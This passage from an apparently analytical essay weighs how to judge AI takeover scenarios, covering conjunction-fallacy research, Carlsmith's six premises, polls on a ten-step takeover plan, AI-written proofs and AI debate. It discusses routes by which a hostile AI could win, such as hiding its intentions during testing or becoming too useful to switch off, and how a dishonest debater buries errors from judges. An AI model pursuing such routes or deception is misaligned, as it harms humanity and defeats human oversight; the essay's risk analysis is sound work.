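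Other experiments in the paper are closer to takeover scenarios. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman also asked the forecasters about oil and 245 students about floods.

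| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The forecasters gave the story about Poland more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave its ending.

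A detail seems to have this effect mainly when it helps to explain something else in the story. In another experiment, students considered a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly said he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a different man, and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, only 29% made the mistake.

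Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. One group of students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked how likely it was that he "killed one of his employees". Another group ranked the same killing with a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, and on average placed it higher. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't obvious. A scenario writer looks for the same qualities in a plot. Sable's pandemic, for example, gives people a reason to hand over their computers.

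Imagining or explaining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group gave him. In experiments published in 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to explain an event in the later life of a clinical patient, then told them the event was hypothetical. The people who had explained the event still rated it more likely than those who had not.

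People who write takeover scenarios may end up more convinced than the evidence justifies, because they have to imagine and explain a takeover at length. The same applies to a sceptic who writes a detailed story in which humanity survives.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Critics have questioned how to interpret these results, because people might read "Linda is a bank teller" as meaning that she is not a feminist, in which case choosing the other description is no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by having new students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. The share making the mistake fell to 57% when the shorter statement said Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, and to 56% when people were asked which statement they would bet $10 on. Some of the original 85% may therefore have misunderstood,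 but probably not most of them. Physicians made the same mistake about patients' symptoms 91% of the time on average, and 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question had understood the task as the researchers intended.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the mistake can disappear if researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many women out of a hundred fit each description. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, on Jason Collins's blog, is somewhat favorable to his approach, but less so to his attempts to discredit the original findings. If Gigerenzer is right, readers might judge a takeover scenario better by asking in how many of a hundred possible futures the first step happens, then in how many of those the next step happens, and so on.

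The Polish result also has a weakness, because different people answered the two questions. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that reading about an invasion might have made one group of forecasters realise that an invasion was fairly likely and would end diplomatic relations. Their 0.47% could then be reasonable, and the other group's estimate could be too low because they hadn't thought of this.

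A takeover scenario can give readers a good reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a takeover if it describes a route they had overlooked. Their estimate for takeover in general must be at least as high as their estimate for that scenario. If an expert later finds a fatal flaw in the scenario, readers should lower their general estimate only by the amount the scenario had raised it.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to judge probability.

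### Thirty paths to one ending

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the details of their own story to be wrong. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that they can't name the coming breakthroughs in order, just as they can't forecast the exact weather a month ahead. But they think the ending is an "easy call", meaning people can predict it because nearly all paths lead to it. They say that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing than one, but that they lacked the time and space to write them.

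Many unlikely paths can indeed add up to a likely ending. Suppose there are thirty independent scenarios like the ten-step one, each with an 11% chance. The probability that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.89³⁰ ≈ 0.97

A critic could correctly call every one of the thirty improbable and still be wrong to doubt the ending.

Tversky and Kahneman give a reason to think people underrate endings like this. They warn that people who judge probability by constructing scenarios will rate an outcome that needs one sequence of likely steps above an equally probable outcome that could happen in many ways, each unlikely. People might therefore overestimate the probability of a single vivid takeover story and underestimate the probability of takeover in general.

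However, the 97% depends on the paths being independent. Suppose all thirty require the AI to hide its intentions during testing, and that this has a 30% chance of succeeding. In the other 70% of cases every path fails, so the total cannot exceed 30%, however many paths share this requirement.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest three other ways their story could have begun. A breakthrough in memory or learning could produce much more capable AIs. Progress could stall for a decade, until researchers found a better algorithm. Or AI could improve gradually and spread through the economy until one day it became able to push humanity aside. Each opening leads to a takeover only if the AI has goals that conflict with ours, is powerful enough to win, and gets the chance to try. Because the three stories share these requirements, they are much weaker evidence than three independent stories would be.

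Yudkowsky and Soares come close to accepting this when they say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of their book, not on the story's details. They also say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. So they and their critics mostly disagree about a few conditions that every path has to meet. More stories would not answer the three open questions that, according to Kraus's review in Lawfare, the risk of extinction depends on: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

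Only the second of Kraus's questions is about whether a hostile AI could win, and there too the two sides disagree about which steps every path shares. Someone who thinks an AI would have to stay hidden for years sees that as an obstacle on every path. Someone who expects the AI to win thinks some paths avoid it, because the AI could instead make itself too useful to switch off or spread too widely for anyone to remove.

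Long lists of paths can also mislead. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how people who are reluctant to call anything extremely unlikely may give 5% to a path that deserves 1%. That hardly matters for one path, but with thirty independent paths it raises the probability that at least one works from 26% to 79%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to deal with shared steps is to leave out the plot and estimate only what nearly every path needs. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this for the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI that makes plans, understands how power would help it, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises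 above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
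| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable. Using his lowest and highest plausible figures for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but did not change the individual figures.

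The premises leave out most of what makes a scenario vivid. They don't specify how many AIs there are, how they get money or what weapons they use, so stories with different details could satisfy all six. Carlsmith noted a few exceptions, such as a dangerous AI that somebody deploys by accident, and would have added a percentage point or two for them.

The fourth and fifth premises are the closest to the question of whether a hostile AI could win. If the first three are true, the chance that humanity permanently loses power is

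0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26

The 40% already assumes damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thought things would look dire by then, but still gave people a better-than-even chance of stopping the AIs. He has since said he was considering a higher figure, because a world that fails to prevent the first trillion dollars of damage may also fail to prevent the rest. Raising the 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%.

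### The multiple stage fallacy

Multiplying a long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses an example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance:

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

After Trump had passed four of the six stages, the same method would have given him a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination. His win alone doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was too low, but the markets' figure suggests that the stages were much less independent than six coin tosses. A candidate who wins the early contests is probably more popular than Silver had thought, which makes him more likely to win the later ones.

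Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such estimates. People don't raise the probability of later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding. They overlook other routes that skip a stage. And they avoid figures close to 0% or 100%, so each additional stage lowers the overall estimate even if that stage is almost certain to succeed.

A LessWrong commenter illustrated the first mistake with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. If the three colours are equally likely, the chance of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is one in three. Multiplying one-third by itself a hundred times gives a number very close to zero, which is wrong because if the first bean is blue, all the others must be blue too.

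Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that the mistake may sound more persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy. They have learned to distrust long stories, so a low probability at the end of a long list of stages looks to them like good judgement.

### Does the warning apply to Carlsmith?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. He says that if somebody tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their overall probability drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them. Carlsmith had also published a three-step version, for which Soares gave his own figures.

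| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones permanently disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% |

When Soares estimated all six premises instead, his total fell to about 69%. He took this as a sign that he was making the mistake himself. Carlsmith's total was about 5% with either list, but that is weak evidence in his favour because he had tried to make the two lists agree.

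The fallacy can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares's figure is about 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the first step, 2.7 times for the second and nearly five times for the third. They disagree most about whether people would stop misaligned AIs after deployment, and combining the steps differently wouldn't resolve that. Soares also says the difference is too large to be only a matter of method.

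Soares's better criticism is that breaking one outcome into a list of requirements makes it look unlikely, which favours the other outcome. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are careful and competent. If the probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. These numbers are illustrations, not Soares's estimates. A forecaster should write a list for each outcome and check that the two resulting probabilities add up to 100%.

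Carlsmith replied that some events do require many things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. If some factor connects the steps, he would make that factor its own step. In Trump's case, the forecaster could estimate the chance that Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then the chance that he would win if he was. Carlsmith also doubted that many paths to catastrophe could avoid his premises, since almost any such story includes enormous damage and people losing control.

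Jeff Kaufman had defended the method earlier, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other plausible route to revival. He adds that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can measure those rates, and nobody can do that for a takeover. Kaufman admits that his first attempt had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

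The warning therefore applies when some steps are optional, when later probabilities ignore what success at earlier steps would reveal, or when the forecaster won't use extreme probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities is correct, even for a long list, if every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier steps into account.

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether somebody has avoided the mistake. A philosophy blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book listed five ways humanity might escape. Perhaps nobody ever builds a dangerous AI (10%), ordinary training makes it safe (70%), better methods do (70%), people see a near miss and shut it down (60%), or it simply can't defeat us (20%). The chance that all five fail is

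0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The blogger knew about the fallacy and had made each figure conditional on the earlier escapes failing. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that this wasn't enough, partly because the blogger still relied on general uncertainty about each stage. As a parody, Harms imagined giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Every figure sounds optimistic, but together they imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, and the blogger had pointed out that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities.

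The figure most relevant to whether an AI could win is the blogger's last one, an 80% chance that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity if every other protection had failed. The total is only 2.6% mostly because the blogger expects that such a conflict will never happen.

### Ten steps on Twitter

In 2023 another blogger, who thought such an AI would obviously win, ran a series of Twitter polls to find out which step people doubted. Voters had to assume that a superintelligence was already loose on the internet, could copy itself, was smarter and much faster than people, and wanted to kill everyone. To avoid complaints about magic, the blogger ruled out self-improvement and the invention of fundamentally new technology, and limited the AI to a simple plan that people could understand. The plan's ten steps began with making money and hiring people and ended with taking control,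 automating infrastructure and killing everyone. For each step, voters were to assume that the earlier ones had worked.

On the plan as a whole, 34.1% favoured the AI and 49.1% did not. (The polls also had an option for people who only wanted to see the results.) The step that voters doubted most was stopping other superintelligences from existing, which 48.6% thought would probably fail and 43.7% thought would probably work. The blogger considered this a reasonable objection, since rival AIs could fight back. But it applies more to this plan than to takeover in general, because in *AI 2027* humanity loses even though neither of the leading AIs eliminates the other.

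The other answers suggest that many voters weren't judging the steps separately. By the last step, the AI controlled the world, had essentially unlimited resources and wanted nobody left alive, yet about a third of voters still expected humans to survive. At an earlier step, voters were supposed to assume that the AI already had money and employees, but they doubted that it could get more done with them almost as much as they doubted that it could make money at all.

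About 30% rejected each of the last five steps, and the blogger concluded that they were mostly the same people. If different people had rejected each step at random, the share accepting all five would have been

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

If the same people had rejected every step, the overall figure would have been 70%. The polls didn't link each person's answers, so the blogger had to infer from the totals that the same people tended to reject several steps. The inference is plausible because 34.1% favoured the AI overall, far more than the blogger would have expected if doubts about each step had been independent.

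The voters were Twitter users who came across the polls and chose to answer, and the blogger called the sample "quite unique and biased", so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The pattern in the answers is more informative. It suggests that many people first decide whether they believe in an AI much more capable than humans, then answer the questions about individual steps to match. Adding detail to a step these people reject is unlikely to persuade them, because their doubt is about the AI itself.

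## Would people be able to follow a realistic scenario?

Yudkowsky and Soares think readers would find a realistic scenario hard to believe and hard to follow, so they didn't try to write one. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they describe Sable's story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of odd, accidental details, any of which would make readers of a story suspicious. They compare the problem to travelling back to 1925 and describing life today. Most people then had never listened to the radio, driven a car or seen a refrigerator. A visitor explaining social media or widespread obesity would have to describe one unfamiliar technology after another, and the listener would need a new worldview to make sense of them.

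They also slowed the story down. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says they could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and jumped straight to a superintelligence. They consider that entirely plausible but thought it would feel less so. As an example of how strange real events can be, they mention a headline in which one company releases a pornographic anime companion, wins a Department of Defense contract and has a chatbot that identifies as Adolf Hitler. Few readers would accept this in a novel, but it all happened with the AI company xAI and its chatbot Grok.

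### Strange things will happen, but which ones?

A scenario can be plausible because readers find it easy to believe, or because it is likely to happen. The experiments on the conjunction rule show that adding a well-chosen detail makes a story easier to believe even though it makes the story less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares make a different distinction, between a story that is likely and one that resembles what will happen.

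Suppose that 1,000 strange things could happen on the way to a takeover, each with a 1% chance and independently of the others. The probability that none of them happens is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. A story with nothing strange in it is therefore almost certain to be wrong. But putting in a particular strange event makes it worse, because that event is 99 times likelier not to happen than to happen. The plain story is more likely than any other single story, even though about ten strange things will probably happen. A writer who wants to resemble the real future should include about ten, and will almost certainly choose the wrong ones.

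So Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably defend a tidy story that they expect to be wrong. But the strangeness of real events doesn't support their claim that the AI would win. Accidents can help people as easily as they can help an AI. In the Grok headline, for example, an AI embarrassed its makers.

The comparison with 1925 may also exaggerate the problem, because that listener has missed a century. A reader of *AI 2027* had to imagine only a few years, although a superintelligence might fit a lot of change into them. People also often disbelieve forecasts they understand. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, experts were saying AI wouldn't master human language soon. Those experts could have followed a story about ChatGPT, but they would have thought it was wrong.

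### An opponent that readers can beat

The blogger who ran the 2023 Twitter polls later suspected that limiting the AI so heavily to make a scenario believable could backfire. If a writer shows how little an AI would need to win, readers may assume that this is all it would have. They start to think of humanity as the underdog in a film and look for the hero who will beat the machine. The blogger thought that the more a writer trims a scenario to fit people's sense of what is realistic, the less accurately readers understand the opponent.

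Readers may also dismiss a scenario that includes unfamiliar technology, as people dismissed Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story. A scenario limited to familiar tools avoids this problem. If it works, it also supports the conclusion that an AI with additional, new tools could win, since that AI could still use the familiar ones.

But that argument doesn't help if a sceptic finds a flaw in the limited plan. The writer then has to say that a real superintelligence would think of something better. The sceptic will ask what that would be, and the usual answer is that people might not recognise it.

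### The air conditioner

Arbital explains this with the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. If a visitor suggested running cold river water over the surfaces inside, the householder would see why that might work. But even a perfect blueprint of an air conditioner would seem no more useful to the householder than a drawing of a cupboard until somebody explained the physics. An air conditioner depends on the relation between pressure and temperature and on electricity to run the compressor, and nobody in the eleventh century knew about either.

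Strong cognitive uncontainability means that we would not recognise a winning strategy even if we saw it, because it depends on facts we lack. It is easy to confuse with several milder conditions.

| The plan is one that people ... | Example | Could a human author write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| did not think of, but could have | River water, for the householder | Yes, once somebody thinks of it |
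| could not find, but recognise once they see it | A deep chess move, with the engine's analysis | Only if something more skilled supplies it |
| accept only after learning new facts | An air conditioner, for the householder | Not until somebody discovers the facts |
| could never understand | An air conditioner, for a chimpanzee | No |

People can fail to predict a better chess player's moves without being in a situation as extreme as the householder's. A spectator can be surprised by every move and still see why it was good when a commentator explains it. Saying that nobody could follow a superintelligence's plan is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that nobody could predict it.

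It is also a stronger claim than they need. People in the eleventh century couldn't have worked out the best way to cool a house, but they could have planned in detail how to cool one a little with river water. Likewise, a superintelligence's best plan might be impossible for us to recognise, while its tenth-best plan was simple enough to explain in a paperback and still good enough to win. Strong uncontainability explains why nobody can write down the best plan, but not why nobody could write down any plan that works, so a sceptic can still fairly ask for one. If only plans beyond our understanding would work, people must already have good defences against the plans they can understand.

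### Where might there be facts we lack?

Such plans are more likely in some subjects than in others. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and the weaknesses people have found in it were often surprising, so there are probably more to find. The comparison of the tenth and twentieth centuries that Yampolskiy quotes supports the same conclusion.

By contrast, people know the rules of some subjects very well. Chemists have precisely measured how substances react and know why, so they can be confident that no intelligence, however great, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

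The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is old and enormous but we see no sign of anyone else in it, also suggests limits on what advanced minds can do. If faster-than-light travel were possible, civilisations could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that even the most advanced minds can't travel faster than light. But this is evidence only against spectacular abilities, and an AI wouldn't need faster-than-light travel to take over one planet.

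The chemistry argument has a similar limit. A plan can obey every law we know and still depend on a fact that nobody has noticed. For example, a plan could have relied on the flaws in PHP that existed for years before researchers found them in October 2026. Once the researchers explained the flaws, programmers understood them quickly enough to write a fix. A missing fact about software may take only an afternoon to teach, whereas the householder would need to learn several centuries of physics. A superintelligence's plan could depend on new facts of either kind.

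Surprises seem most likely in psychology. The AI that beat champion debaters apparently had not found an unknown psychological weakness to exploit, since it won mostly through the volume of its arguments, but it was not a superintelligence.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas for Schut and colleagues were Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for every new idea. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's main calculations. Finally they tried a new set based on the same ideas. The published percentages correspond to these scores, which don't identify the players:

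| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The players' comments suggest that they usually understood an idea when they saw it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster had moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the other side, then retreated it to the same square. The grandmaster called this "clever" and correctly explained what it achieved. Players described other ideas as "something new" and "not natural". AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to how many pieces it has, and it readily switches from one side of the board to the other.

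Even so, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the second set of puzzles. Some of them mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The player who studied the idea of using extra space to make up for having fewer pieces doesn't seem to have learned it. That player had found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one.

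The improvement is also less certain than it looks from the totals. Nobody took both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so the second set might have been easier, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. Selecting teachable ideas probably also helped the players improve.

A grandmaster already knows every rule of chess, so the game can't show whether people would recognise something like an air conditioner. It can at most show whether strong play makes sense to people who have all the facts, and sometimes it doesn't. A reader of *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, a LessWrong post, cited endgame tablebases, which are complete records of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. In one such ending, a rook and knight beat two knights in 262 moves. A player can check that every move is legal, and a computer has calculated that the moves win, but the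 reader doubted that such play breaks down into parts small enough for a person to hold in mind.

The same reader cited the psychologist Thomas Griffiths's argument that people divide problems into parts because they have limited time, computing power and communication. An AI with looser limits would have less need to do this. If that is right, people might be unable to follow its plan even if they knew every fact in it.

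### Proofs that people checked before they understood them

The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 are a tougher test than the chess puzzles because nobody selected them for being easy to teach. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote the next day that hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says that for large sets of simple equations, finding a solution that satisfies just 1% of them can be intractably hard, even when some solution would satisfy 99%.

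Moshkovitz thought the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics. It cited earlier papers without saying why their results applied, and was built around a new code that she called "some alien craziness". She then spent several weeks studying it with Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and other specialists, with help from GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Podcast about the Topic* that by 30 October she probably understood the proof as well as anyone and had given two talks on it. She now described the code as "Hadamard with a noise test", after a standard code in her field, and could explain it to other specialists at a whiteboard.

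People understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture faster still. The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude. It rules out one kind of enormous quantum speed-up, for yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported that experts had already gone over the proof and understood it, and that four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an explanation for others. Aaronson did not yet understand it, and said he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

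Later that month, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI had generated all the main ideas. The three checked the work carefully and simplified it, so their readers didn't have to work through the original.

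The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to follow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Somebody reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people ran the code successfully within a day, and several independent checkers confirmed the proof. But nobody could explain it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians would probably need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

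Some of the difficulty may be unnecessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no readable paper. The proof was about 60,000 pages long (he had first said more than 250,000, as a joke), and he guessed that most of what he had produced would turn out to be unneeded. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, distinguishes a theorem's "right proof" from its first one. People may eventually be able to follow a much shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis than the one Claude helped to find.

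The proof is also weak evidence for hidden facts like those in the air-conditioner example. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing types. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type. Zador compares Claude's approach to the way Deep Blue beat Kasparov, by searching further than a person could. If that comparison holds up, the obstacle for human readers is the amount of material, as with the 262-move chess ending.

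These cases suggest that experts can often understand AI's new ideas if they have a few weeks, a good reason to try and AI to help them. People under attack might not have that long. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardest test network in less than a day, while Moshkovitz and her colleagues, all leading specialists in the field, needed more than three weeks to understand one proof. The team could also ask Astra about the proof without wondering whether it was deliberately misleading them.

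### No proof checker for strategies

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without understanding it because everybody agrees on the rules a proof must follow, and a program can check that the proof follows them. De Toffoli and Duede object, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that something should be called a proof only if people can share and understand it. That dispute is about what mathematics is for and doesn't affect the truth of the theorem.

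A strategy has no such rules. Whether a plan to take over a company works depends on what its directors, competitors and the police do, and nobody has a list of axioms for how they will behave. If an AI wrote down a winning plan 17 million lines long, no program could confirm that it would win. A strategist also has no reason to make a plan checkable, and one who needs secrecy has a good reason not to. People would have to judge the plan by understanding it or by relying on somebody who did.

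Suppose a trustworthy AI warned a government that another AI's harmless-looking activities would add up to a takeover, and the other AI denied it. Officials could listen to them argue. Researchers on AI debate study roughly this situation, although they are mainly interested in training AIs to be honest.

### One false step among a thousand

The hope behind debate is that a judge can assess an argument without following all of it. The debaters break the argument into smaller claims, one of them challenges a claim that looks wrong, and they break that claim down until the judge can settle a single simple point. If a lie must contain a false step, an honest debater should be able to lead the judge to it.

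*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how people can fail to judge a long argument correctly. In experiments where people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often make a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say exactly the same about a long argument that is sound.

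Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A mathematician can prove that it has smaller factors without finding them. A liar can deny this by picking a number X and making two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without solving a very hard problem, and the liar may not know either. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. In their physics questions, though, they found no easy way to tell the two apart.

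Spot checks help only if there are many errors. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If 100 are false, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to search, or sturdy enough to survive a few mistakes. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Experts are often right to be 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in any reasonable time, because their confidence comes from long experience and concepts the layperson doesn't have.

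A reader can find nothing wrong with the steps they check in a takeover scenario, even if the scenario couldn't happen. An expert who says that a particular step would fail may be right but unable to show it. A longer scenario gives the reader more to check, but if one bad step is enough to make the plan fail, it also has more steps where an error could go unnoticed.

### Making the other side find the mistake

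*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) partly solves the problem by changing who has to find the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A dishonest prover that has hidden an error so well that it can't find the error itself will now struggle to win, because the estimator can give low probabilities to the doubtful claims and the prover can't show which figure is wrong.

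Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. (Three of them found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.) However, some true arguments lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't change the conclusion much.

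A long plan in which every step has to work is a good example of an unstable argument. If it has 100 independent steps and each works with probability 0.999, the whole plan works about 90% of the time. If the estimator lowers each probability to 0.99, the plan's chance of success falls to about 37%. Each change is less than one percentage point, so the prover may be unable to show that any of the estimates is wrong.

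This deliberate caution in the method is sensible if the AI is trying to win approval for its own plan, but less helpful if the AI is trying to warn people. A truthful warning that depended on a hundred delicate steps might lose the debate, and officials would be as unsure as before. The AI would do better if it could find a more robust argument for the same conclusion, for instance that many separate plans would lead to it.

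### Would it look stupid?

*The way AGI wins could look very stupid* argues that a winning plan could be short and simple, rather than long and intricate as assumed above. According to the post, early chess computers valued their pieces much as people had since the eighteenth century. They didn't discover new openings, and they played moves that experts thought ugly, but they won. A superintelligence might similarly choose a plan that people could easily have tried but never did because it sounded ridiculous. People could follow such a plan, but few would find it believable.

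Several readers disagreed about the chess. One said the old programs played ugly moves because they understood the game poorly, and won because they calculated better than people. AlphaZero plays beautifully, and this reader expected very strong play to become elegant. On that view, an early AI takeover might use an unremarkable plan and carry it out extremely well.

Others thought of speedruns, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible. The best ones look insane to a casual player because they rely on obscure glitches. But speedrunners find those glitches by practising on a perfect copy of the game, and an AI would have no perfect copy of the world to practise on. Early speedruns, made before that practice, mostly look like ordinary play done unusually well. If an AI had only one real attempt at a takeover, its plan might look more like an early speedrun than a late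 one.

Readers would reject a stupid-looking plan for the same reason that defenders might ignore it, and a scenario writer has no way to show that it works. Most plans that sound stupid are stupid, and a writer without an AI's ability to pick out the rare exception would probably choose one that failed.

### Or would there be no story at all?

Another LessWrong user suggested that an AI's plan might be a thousand plans at once. Human armies need a simple idea that everyone can organise around, such as landing in northern France. An AI with a much larger working memory could pursue many aims at once and drop any that stopped looking useful. The user, who said they did not play chess, had heard that people can recognise a chess program by how often it changes its plan.

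The main objection was that AI agents were bad at planning, so the first AIs dangerous enough to attempt a takeover might plan less than people do. This objection was stronger when the user posted than it is now, because GPT-6.2 Astra kept up its attacks on AISI's network for a median of 15 hours. But those attacks had one goal, and keeping track of a thousand goals for months would be much harder.

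If an AI could coordinate a thousand small plans, defenders might stop dozens of them without learning that they were connected. But defenders would also have a thousand sets of clues, and might need to connect only a few.

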